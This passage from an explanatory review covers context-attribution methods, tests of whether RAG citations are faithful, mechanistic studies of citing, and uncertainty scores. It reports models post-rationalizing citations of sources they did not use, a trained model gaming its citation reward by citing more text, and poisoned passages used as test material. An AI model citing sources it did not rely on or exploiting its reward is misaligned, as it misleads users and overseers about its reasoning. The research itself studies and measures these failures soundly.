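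*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gets its scores without rerunning the model on altered prompts. It stores a vector for the text leading up to each word in the passages. For a word in the answer, such as "5.25", it finds the places in the passages where the preceding text has the most similar vector, and predicts the next word by a vote among the words at those places. It then computes exact Shapley values for that vote. This is fast and can trace a single number, which suits drug doses and financial ratios. But the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour vote, which stands in for the language model and may not behave as the model does.

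*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of runs that does not depend on the length of the text. Instead of deleting passages, the method gives each one a suppression level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed). The derivatives of the model's output near 0 show how the answer responds to a small increase in each level. A Taylor series, which builds a function from its derivatives at one point, extends this to full suppression. There are too many higher derivatives to compute one by one, so the method estimates them from random combinations, called sketches, and measures the few most uncertain passages directly. It needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, and Liaw and colleagues prove that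 no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning that the higher derivatives shrink fast enough. So far, the evidence for stability comes from one prompt with twelve passages and a model with one billion parameters. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers measured its effect directly. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that ordinary leave-one-out might be faster at this size. The advantage would come with very long texts, although each run takes more computation than usual because it also has to compute derivatives. As with AttriBoT, better estimates of leave-one-out scores would still give duplicate passages a score of zero.

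### How researchers test the scores

Nobody can look up the true influence of a passage, so the standard tests check whether the scores predict what happens when passages disappear. The first is the top-$k$ drop. It removes the $k$ highest-scoring passages together and measures the fall in the log-probability of the answer:

$$\text{drop}_k = v(D) - v(D \setminus \text{top-}k)$$

A larger drop means that the method found passages the answer depended on more. The second test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), covers all the passages. It draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, adds up the scores $\tau_i$ of the passages in each, and compares the totals with the actual probabilities of the answer:

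$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\Bigl\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Bigr\}_{j},\ \bigl\{p(y \mid x, S_j)\bigr\}_{j}\right)$$

The symbol $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both quantities put the subsets in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

Both tests define importance as the effect of deletion on the probability of the original wording, and most of the methods start from the same definition. Exact leave-one-out always gets the largest possible drop for $k = 1$ because it measures that drop for every passage and picks the largest. ContextCite fits its scores to the outcomes of random deletions, which is almost the same exercise as the LDS. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* and found the expected pattern. ContextCite had the highest LDS for all three models on all five datasets.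 AttriBoT had the largest one-passage drop for both Qwen models on the three main datasets, but not for the Llama model.

Planting passages with a known effect gives a more independent test. Wang and colleagues used poisoned passages, which an attacker writes to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They added five per question to a large collection, retrieved fifty passages, and tested how well each method identified the poisoned ones. Any one of the five was usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so the test also involved severe redundancy. The table gives the results on one set of questions, along with the LDS that Trinh and colleagues measured on another. Both studies used eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

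| Method | Model runs per answer with $n$ passages | Access needed | Poisoned passages found | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | Answer probabilities | 24% | – |
| AttriBoT | Up to $n + 1$, many on a smaller model | Probabilities and stored internal calculations | – | 0.76 |
| Shapley, sampled | About $n$ for each random order | Answer probabilities | 82% | – |
| ContextCite | 32 or more (500 in the poisoning test) | Answer probabilities | 83% | 0.87 |
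| TracLLM | Grows with $\log n$ | Answer probabilities, or text alone in one version | 89% | 0.71 |
| AT2 | Less than one, after about 64,000 in training | Attention weights | – | – |
| TokenShapley | No reruns on altered prompts | Internal vectors | – | 0.12 |
| Sketching | Set by the accuracy wanted, whatever $n$ is | Derivatives of the whole model | – | – |

Leave-one-out found only 24% of the poisoned passages because, as in the covenant example, deleting one did little while four others remained. ContextCite's linear fit did much better than its assumptions would suggest, because the poisoned passages only have to score higher than the others, even if all the scores are small. TracLLM did only modestly better than simpler methods. Giving the model each passage alone found 87% in under two seconds, compared with 144 seconds for TracLLM, but the test favors this method because a single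 passage is enough to produce the answer. Asking the model to cite its own sources found 74%, but did far worse in another test, where attackers planted instructions inside long documents. At most a quarter of the passages it cited there were the planted ones.

TokenShapley has a low LDS but matches human labels well. For a Llama model, it chose the passage that people had marked as the source of key words in 92.5% of cases on one dataset and 82.2% on another. On a third, it slightly outperformed ContextCite at finding the sentences that contained the labelled answer. But human labels show which passages support an answer, so a method can match them closely and still predict poorly how the answer would change without a passage.

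The methods a hospital or bank can use also depend on its access to the model. Methods that use attention weights, internal vectors or derivatives require a model that the operator can run and inspect. A commercial service may not report even the probability of a chosen answer. When it does not, TracLLM, a method by Wang and colleagues, can generate new answers from subsets of the passages and compare their wording with the original answer.

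### Separating what the model read from what it already knew

None of these tests shows how the scores behave when the model already knows what a passage contains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had warned that ContextCite could give a low score to a supporting source in that case. Trinh and colleagues studied the problem systematically in July 2026 by controlling what the models knew. They fine-tuned copies of three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) on a collection of cybersecurity documents, so that each copy differed from its original mainly in having learned those documents.

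Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with no passages in the prompt from 42.2% to 76.6% for the Llama model and from 53.8% to 96.8% for the smaller Qwen model. The researchers then built a benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, of 1,987 questions with six passages each, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from a collection that the fine-tuned models had not been trained on. GPT-4o ranked candidate passages by relevance and joined the six it chose into one continuous text, with the order shuffled so that position did not reveal their origin.

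Four metrics each test a different property. Three of them are based on whether the model answers the question correctly, which is closer to what users care about than the probability of a particular wording.

The base-model context attribution score (BCS) concerns the original model, before fine-tuning. It asks whether the $k$ highest-scoring passages are both sufficient and necessary. If $a$ is accuracy under each condition, then

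$$\text{utility} = \frac{a_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{without top-}k}}{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{none}}}$$

and BCS is the square root of their product. Utility is 1 if the top passages alone give the full benefit of the documents. Removal impact is 1 if deleting them loses all of it.

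Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) measures how similarly a method ranks the passages for the original and fine-tuned models, giving most weight to the top of the list. Identical rankings score 1. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so a method needs high scores on both to get a high APS. Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as either learned in fine-tuning or new to the model. Guessing scores 0.5. For SSP, the researchers kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without passages and the original model did not.

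TracLLM was best at finding useful passages, with the highest BCS in seven of nine comparisons. For the largest model, the three passages TracLLM ranked highest were enough to recover the full benefit of the documents (a utility of 1.00), but deleting them lost only 44% of that benefit. The other three passages could evidently supply much of the same information.

Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. CAC ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all methods and models, compared with an average of about 0.33 for two random orderings of six passages. TracLLM scored highest on BCS but was among the least consistent methods. No method had an APS above 0.48. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the probability of the answer, fell once the model had learned the material. TokenShapley's scores, which come from internal vectors, changed only slightly.

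Every method performed close to chance on source separation. TokenShapley had the best result, 0.52 for the Llama model. None of the other cut-offs tested for the two smaller models worked better.

Trinh and colleagues treat the unstable rankings as a failure because, they argue, a passage that helps answer a question does so whether or not the model has also learned its content. Whether the rankings are a failure depends on what it means for a passage to "contribute" to an answer. If it means that the answer depended on the text, a passage's score should fall when the model no longer needs it, and ContextCite's low scores are correct. The same scores are misleading if a passage contributes whenever the knowledge in it supports a correct answer. The first meaning is the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know whether the system relied on the new label. The serious difficulty is that irrelevant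 passages also get low scores, so a low score doesn't show whether a passage was irrelevant or the model had already learned its content.

The separation test was also harsh on the methods. None of them outputs a label for where knowledge came from, so the researchers had to add rules that treated high scores as a sign of new information and low scores as a sign of learned information. Those rules would mislabel any new passage that was unhelpful. The original models also answered many questions before fine-tuning, so some of the supposedly new passages may have contained information they had already learned. The results come from one subject area and from models of modest size. Even so, a usable signal should have produced results clearly above chance. It didn't because, as the worked metformin example shows, a score of 0.01 fits both a passage the model had memorised and one that barely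 mattered.

Examining the model's internal states may help. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal representations with and without the retrieved text, and find a measurable difference that depends on whether the text was in the model's training data. This difference reveals prior exposure to a document, but Yu and colleagues say it does not prove which source the model used for a particular answer.

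### Reading a score in practice

A high score is more informative because it shows that the answer became much less likely without the passage. If a doctor gets an outdated metformin rule and the highest-scoring passage is the old label, the hospital knows which document to remove. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, where Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. ContextCite ranked malicious instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time in tests of two kinds of attack.

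The passage may still fail to support the answer. If a model misreads the interest-rate table as the covenant, its answer will depend heavily on the table, and attribution will identify the table as the source. A mismatch between the source and the answer can therefore help reveal an error. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the highest-scoring sources and asked whether its own statement was correct, the model detected its errors better than it did with the full text. An analyst could similarly check whether the top-ranked passage contains the ceiling.

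A score of 4 also does not mean that a passage supplied twice as much of the answer as one with a score of 2. Log-probabilities add up over the words in an answer, so removing a passage can lower the total more for a long answer than for a short one, even if both depend on the passage equally. Part of the drop may come from phrasing, because an answer that copies a passage's wording becomes less likely without the passage, even if the model would still give the same threshold in other words. And a drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would produce a positive score, although the model would still usually give the same answer.

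A passage with a low score may still support the answer, and a clinician may still have reason to cite it. The score may be low because the passage is irrelevant, but also because another passage contains the same information, the model learned it in training, or the passage affected the answer through an earlier sentence. Software that discards low-scoring passages could delete the evidence a user needs to verify the answer. Trinh and colleagues raise the same concern about training methods that treat attribution scores as direct evidence, such as SelfCite, which rewards citations according to the effect of deleting the cited text.

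Two extra runs can narrow down the explanation. Running the model with no passages shows how likely the answer was from parametric knowledge alone. That probability was 0.88 in the metformin example and 0.1 in the covenant example. Removing all the passages that contain the same fact, instead of one at a time, reveals redundancy. In the covenant example, this lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The run without passages tests the documents as a group, so it cannot distinguish between individual documents. Trinh and colleagues included this run in their versions of ContextCite and TracLLM, and both still did no better than chance at telling learned passages from new ones.

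Attribution is probably more informative for a private loan agreement than for a well-known drug rule, because the model is unlikely to already know the private contract's terms. If the current metformin label received attribution scores near zero, the doctor would not know whether the system would follow a revised label.

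## Whether the model used the sources it cites

Context attribution measures a passage's influence on the answer without relying on the answer's citations. The model writes a citation such as "[3]" as part of the answer, and nothing guarantees that it points to the passage that shaped the claim.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, give a formal definition. Let $A$ be the set of passages retrieved for a question, and let $s$ be a statement in the answer that cites passage $a_j$. Models often attach citations to a word or two, such as "tallest" in an answer about penguins, so the definition also refers to the underlying claim $c$, here that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The citation $(s, a_j)$ is faithful if

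- $a_j \in A$, meaning that the search retrieved the passage;
- $a_j$ supports $c$;
- $a_j$ causally influenced $c$.

The second requirement is citation correctness. The 2024 preprint by Wallat and colleagues applied the last two requirements to the statement $s$ itself. The change matters because a passage can contain the word "tallest" without supporting any claim about penguins.

Post-rationalization violates the third requirement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then look for a passage that mentions Berlin. If the passage names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model did not use the passage to produce its answer. A passage about Berlin's nightlife would make the citation incorrect as well.

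No single test can establish causal influence, so Wallat and colleagues derived two conditions that any faithful citation must meet. First, if the relevant information in the cited passage is altered, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it another way, such as from a different passage or from memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. The first condition allows for duplicate passages, which leave-one-out scores cannot handle, but they tested only the second because one cannot tell from the answer whether the model switched sources.

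### The planting test

The study tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model was given questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with the five best-matching Wikipedia passages. The statements to which it attached citations were short, with a median length of four tokens.

The researchers then added a cited statement, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to the end of another passage. They ran the model again on the same question and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement. In one case the altered passage was Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now ended "at a time when that Carl Weathers". Command R+ cited it as a source for the casting of *Rocky*, alongside the two passages it had cited before.

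The researchers used three kinds of passage. They took the first from an unrelated question and added it to the original five. The other two kinds were already in the prompt. The model had judged one kind relevant but not cited it, and had cited the other for a different statement. The researchers discarded runs in which the new answer no longer contained the original statement.

| Passage that received the words | Runs | Runs where the statement reappeared | Altered passage cited for it | Share of those runs |
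|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The preprint and the published version give the same main figure, 57%, which both abstracts describe as the share of citations that lack faithfulness or are post-rationalized. The figure is the share of matched runs in which planted words led to a citation, under the most favourable of three conditions, so it does not mean that 57% of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful.

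The test assumes that the altered passage does not contain the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited an altered passage and ran the question again with only that passage. The model reproduced the statement 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when given the passages it had originally cited. The gap suggests that most altered passages did not supply the answer. But even with the originally cited passages, the model reproduced the statement less than half the time, so the check is weak evidence about any one case. Wallat and colleagues suspect that the low rate is partly due to unstable generation.

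### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited. They required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original choice. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

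Their main improvement was a control. A model might cite a passage even without the planted words, so they measured that rate too and subtracted it:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original prompt and, with deterministic generation, the model repeats its original answer. Passages from unrelated questions required an actual control run, in which the model and three models trained from it cited one of these passages in 17 of 7,625 cases.

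The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If a researcher counts any citation of the altered passage in the new answer, the planted rates are 79% to 90%. The control rate is 100%, because the researcher chose the passage for having been cited in the original answer. On this measure, planting the words made a citation 10 to 21 percentage points less likely. Without the control, the planted rates could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

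Khan and Bhuyan treat this as a warning about raw rates. It would invalidate the 55% figure for Command R+ if Wallat and colleagues had counted citations anywhere in the answer, but they report counting citations for the selected statement. When Khan and Bhuyan scored their own data that way, the control rate fell to almost zero and a clear effect remained. The 55% figure is therefore not an obvious artefact, but it is uncontrolled, because neither team ran the control on Command R+.

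The table gives the attributable rates for the Qwen model, in percentage points, with every citation matched to its claim.

| Question set | Retrieved but not cited | From an unrelated question | Cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

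The first column is the main measure. In the last column, only the RAGTruth figure comes from enough questions to be reliable. Rates in the first column vary fivefold, which is a good reason not to quote any single rate as a property of a model. Neither study used clinical or financial documents.

These results also don't show that the small model cites more faithfully than Command R+. Command R+ could add the altered passage to its existing citations, while Qwen had to drop one to include it. The planted text differed as well, and a complete name is more natural to cite than four words from the middle of a sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those where the wording changed. Dividing the Command R+ counts by all runs instead of only matched ones gives 9%, 39% and 35%.

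Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations better reflect the sources it used. They compared the Qwen model with three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had trained from it by rewarding final answers that matched a reference. On the main measure, Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from Qwen on any question set. R-Search was slightly worse on all four sets, with a significant difference of 3.0 points on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. This fits the earlier result from MedAgent-R1, where rewarding only correct answers left more claims unsupported.

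The researchers gave each agent the same five passages to keep the evidence constant, and did not let it search, even though it had learned to search. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources. In this setup, Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model.

### What a moved citation shows about use

In both experiments, a few matching words with no supporting content changed a citation but not the answer. Models sometimes choose citations by surface wording, and when they do, they can cite a passage that had no part in the answer.

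A wrong citation does not show that the answer came from memory. Qwen may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the Ledger article, written the sentence from that article, and then cited the wrong number. In that case, it used the documents but mislabelled the source. Command R+ kept its two original citations for Carl Weathers, and those may have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading, in which the model is following an instruction to cite the passages, since the altered passage now contains the words of the claim. They did not check cases by hand to see how often this applies.

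The test also never produces the failure that motivates it, a correct citation to a source that played no part in the answer. A citation to Nixon's speech is incorrect, so an ordinary support check would catch it. Planting words can only make the motivating failure more plausible, by showing that the model has a way of choosing citations that does not depend on whether it used the source. Ignoring the planted words doesn't show that a model's citations are faithful either, because the model could answer from memory and then match passages by meaning, carefully enough that the planted words don't affect its choice.

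Changing the facts in the passages gives more direct evidence of whether a model is answering from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces the value a model asserts in every passage that contains it, then checks whether the model still asserts the old value. If it does, the value must have come from parametric knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B, 390 of the tested claims followed the passages and 35 came from memory. All 35 claims from memory carried a citation, as did 96% of those that followed the passages. For the 3B version, the figures were 95% and 94% respectively. The presence of a citation therefore did not help readers tell the two kinds of claim apart.

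This is close to the hospital's problem with a revised drug label. In a small share of cases, the model would give the old metformin threshold but cite the new label. A doctor who opened the label would see the conflict. When the model's memory and the documents agree, opening the label would not reveal that the model had relied on memory. The experiment doesn't measure how often that happens, because it deliberately makes the two disagree.

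### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. Their method, activation patching, needs two nearly identical runs. In one, the prompt contains a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", followed by the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" In the other, the document is a sentence of the same form about something else. The instructions tell the model to cite the document if it is relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

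After the answer, the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the difference $L$ between the scores that the model gives these two options. They then copied the internal activations (the numbers a component produces) from one run into the same place in the other, and recalculated. For a patch from the relevant run into the irrelevant one, the effect is

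$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing. Patches in the opposite direction show which components are necessary for citing.

No single component controls whether the model cites. The first layer enriches the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and later processing carries this to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet swapping the activation at that one word restored or broke the citing behaviour. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this activation as an internal flag that the document and the question mention the same entity. Components in layers 10 to 20 then add further checks, and later layers raise the score of the bracket. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15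 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. These results suggest that several conditions must hold together before the model cites.

The model's representation of the answer itself ("Kampala") was not among the points that most affected the decision to cite, although it should matter a great deal if citations depend on using the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that this decision may come from a shallow matching process that runs in parallel with answering. In a clinical system, such a process might favour any passage that mentions metformin, including one on contrast scans.

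The experiment cannot show that this would happen. Its irrelevant documents were about different entities, so matching names was enough to identify the relevant one. A harder test would include a document about Uganda that does not name the capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. But late effects were concentrated at the answer's position, so some connection is possible.

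Adjusting the components confirmed their role. Making the components that promote citing 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. Weakening a set of necessary components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, where questions require several documents, but the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. These adjustments change how readily the model cites, so a citation they add is no better evidence that the model used the source than one that was there before.

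Other evidence from inside models complicates the idea that they simply match sources to an answer afterwards. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models whether an answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. A model keeps a cache of vectors for the text it has processed and uses it when processing later words. When the researchers removed or replaced the document's part of the cache after the model had answered, its report about the source never changed. When they copied in the question-and-answer part from another run, which had identical words but a different document, the report always matched that other run. The models were using a trace left over from answering, rather than re-reading the document to check for a match.

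The trace is at least partly related to actual use. In the two smaller models, pushing the stored vectors along the same direction during answering switched the answer's source between document and memory in 51% to 85% of cases. But Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether the trace records that the model used a document or only that a useful one was available. Their tests used one-word reports about simple facts, and inline citations may work differently.

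Reliance on memory is not necessarily a bad sign either. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measured activity in two Llama models as the models wrote citation numbers. Correct citations came with stronger activity in the layers associated with stored knowledge. One explanation is that the models were checking the retrieved text against that knowledge. The study counted a citation as correct if the source supported the claim, so it did not directly test faithfulness, but it suggests that many claims come from both the retrieved text and the model's memory. If so, the definition's third requirement is a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no verdict on a citation depends on the chosen threshold.

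### Rewarding citations for their effect

If rewards for correct answers do not improve citations, developers can reward the citations themselves. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do this with the deletion tests used in context attribution. For a statement $s$, a full set of source text $D$ and the cited sentences $E$, they add two quantities. The first is how far the statement's log-probability drops when the cited sentences disappear, which tests whether they are necessary. The second is how well it holds up when only those sentences remain, which tests whether they are sufficient. The log-probability under the full text cancels, leaving

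$$\text{reward}(E) = \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid D \setminus E)$$

The model can calculate this reward itself, without human labels. In the simplest version, it generates ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid this extra work on every answer, Chuang and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of answers with the same text, where one answer had better citations than the other.

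The starting model, LongCite-8B, already cited individual sentences. Its citation F1, which combines precision and recall, was 73.8. Choosing the best of ten candidates raised it to 77.5, training alone raised it to 77.9, and the two together raised it to 79.1. Training hardly affected the correctness of the answers.

The model also learned to exploit the reward by citing more text instead of better text, because the highest-reward citations it was trained on tended to be slightly longer. Its precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9 to 62.9. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the shorter citations in the training pairs with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3.

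These scores measure citation correctness, because GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. They do not show that the citations became more faithful, even though the training reward is causal. ContextCite, which estimates influence directly, scored 68.9 on the same benchmark even with 256 deletions per response, below the original LongCite model's 73.8. The paper does not test whether the trained model resists planted words or follows a changed fact.

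The reward also has the same weaknesses as deletion. In the earlier covenant example, where passages A and B both give the debt ceiling, citing A alone gives a reward of zero, because the model is just as likely to give the right figure from B. Citing both gives a reward of 2.2, because the figure is nine times less likely when both are missing. An analyst needs only one of them, and would prefer the contract to a memo that repeats it. In the metformin example, where the model already knew the threshold, the best possible reward is 0.02, so training would provide almost no signal about which passage to cite. Trinh and colleagues' warning about SelfCite applies most strongly to facts the model already knows.

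*REFACT* (2026) uses a related reward, which checks whether the cited content can answer the question. Adding it gave the best average performance for models with four and eight billion parameters. However, a passage can earn this reward without having influenced the model's answer. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training, by planting words and penalizing the model when its citation follows them, but they have not tried this. The penalty would usefully teach a model to ignore stray words, but the model could still answer from memory.

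Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a claim comes from parametric knowledge, the model should cite "model memory" or nothing. This would lower citation recall as evaluators now measure it. The model would also have to identify where its claim came from. The work on source reports gives some reason to think that models store relevant information, but not that they can report it reliably.

### Whether a correct citation is enough

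A doctor who finds the threshold on the metformin label has the same good reason to believe it whether the model read the label, remembered the threshold or guessed. Worledge and colleagues point out that supporting sources do not depend on the model, since they would support the same output from any other model. They list only corroborative attribution as a requirement for question answering and fact-checking, where a person verifies the output.

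The objection is sound for a reader who checks each claim that matters. It applies to more cases than critics of post-rationalization tend to allow, including many in which a decision must be justified. A doctor who records the drug label as the reason for withholding metformin is giving their own reason, which is valid if the label supports withholding the drug. The notes don't need to explain how the model reached its answer.

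Wallat and colleagues reply that medical and legal documents are often too complex to simply compare with the answer, and that readers could judge an answer by the credibility of its sources if they knew the model had used them. They are right that checking is difficult. But a model can misread an excellent guideline, so knowing that it used the guideline is a poor substitute for knowing that the guideline supports the claim.

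The stronger case for faithfulness concerns answers that nobody has checked yet. Suppose a hospital verifies 200 citations and finds them all correct. That is reasonable evidence that the model will handle next year's guidelines too, provided it based its answers on the documents. If it answered from memory and then found passages that agreed, the result shows only that its memory matches the current documents. The two kinds of system would have identical records until a document changed. A bank might therefore discover which kind it has only when it amends a covenant or takes on a borrower whose contract defines EBITDA unusually, which is when an error is most likely.

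Investigating a mistake also requires knowing what caused it. If a doctor receives the wrong threshold, the hospital needs to know whether to replace a document, repair the search or stop relying on the model for that subject. A citation added after the answer was generated could lead the hospital to choose the wrong fix. Worledge and colleagues therefore call for identifying both the sources that support an output and those that influenced it when debugging, drafting documents, and making decisions with models. In their example of summarising clinical notes, the notes should support the summary, and developers should also know if irrelevant training material shaped it.

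An operator can test whether the model follows a source without settling what every citation means. The hospital can put a copy of the metformin label in a test collection, change the threshold from 30 to 35 wherever it appears, and ask the doctor's question again. If the answer still gives 30 and cites the altered label, the model is not following its source on that point. An answer of 35 shows that the model can follow the label when it differs from what the model learned in training, which is most of what the hospital needs to know before the label is next revised.

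## How confidence scores are computed

In daily use, unlike in a test, nobody knows the right answer yet, so most methods compute a confidence score indirectly. They measure how uncertain the model's output is and assume that uncertain answers are wrong more often.

### Where uncertainty enters

Uncertainty can come from the question itself, as when a doctor asks about metformin at an eGFR of 40 without mentioning whether the patient already takes it. The collection may lack the document that answers the question, or the search may miss it. The search may also return irrelevant passages, or passages that conflict, such as the old and new metformin labels. The model may misread a good passage. Models also usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

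A single confidence score combines different causes of uncertainty, which need different remedies. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which another search might fix, from uncertainty due to ambiguity or conflicting evidence, which may call for a clarifying question. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) lists outdated information, disputed opinions and ambiguous questions among the causes of conflict. A newer label overrides an old one, for example, but two current guidelines can also disagree.

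The search component gives each passage a similarity score, but this score is not the probability that the answer is right. The software calculates it before the model writes anything, so it is the same whatever the model answers. It also measures whether a passage is on the topic, and passages on the topic can be wrong. *NOVA* (2026) sorts retrieved passages into those that support the right answer, those that support a wrong one, those that are related but insufficient, and those that are irrelevant. Only the irrelevant passages should reliably get low similarity scores. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) manually checked 100 failed answers with high uncertainty and traced 67% of them to a top-ranked passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory.

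Similarity can still contribute to a score. *AB-RAG* (2026) adds up three weighted signals: the model's own certainty, the agreement between answer and evidence, and how cleanly the search separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. It clips the total to between 0 and 1, so the result looks like a probability, but a score of 0.8 can be read as "right 80% of the time" only if someone has checked the scores against answers known to be right or wrong.

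### Token probabilities and predictive entropy

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes. For an answer $r$ with $N$ tokens, and an input $x$ containing the question and the passages, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(r_i \mid r_{<i}, x)$$

where $r_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $r_i$. This takes almost no extra computation, but it needs access to the probabilities.

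Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. The usual correction for an answer of $N$ tokens is to take the $N$th root of the product, which gives 0.95 for both. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. The correction can also obscure a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose a twenty-token sentence about metformin has nineteen tokens at 0.99, and the threshold, "30", at 0.5. The corrected score is 0.96, although the model was close to writing a different number. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) describes two methods, MARS and TokenSAR,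 that give more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning.

Predictive entropy takes account of the other answers the model could have given:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x) \ln P(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is low when one answer takes most of the probability and high when many answers are about equally likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so the software samples several and averages their negative log-probabilities. The weakness of this method is that it counts every wording as a separate answer, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" raise the entropy even though they mean the same thing.

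Another method, P(True), shows the model the question and its own proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token.

### Semantic entropy and agreement

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by grouping answers with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question. A second model then compares them, and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The entropy is calculated over the groups $c$:

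$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

When token probabilities are available, adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group gives $P(c \mid x)$. Without them, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well, so the method can be used with a model that returns only text.

Suppose an analyst's system answers the question about the December debt ceiling ten times. Seven answers mean 5.25, two mean 5.00 and one means 5.75. Then

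$$SE = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten answers that all differ in meaning would have an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

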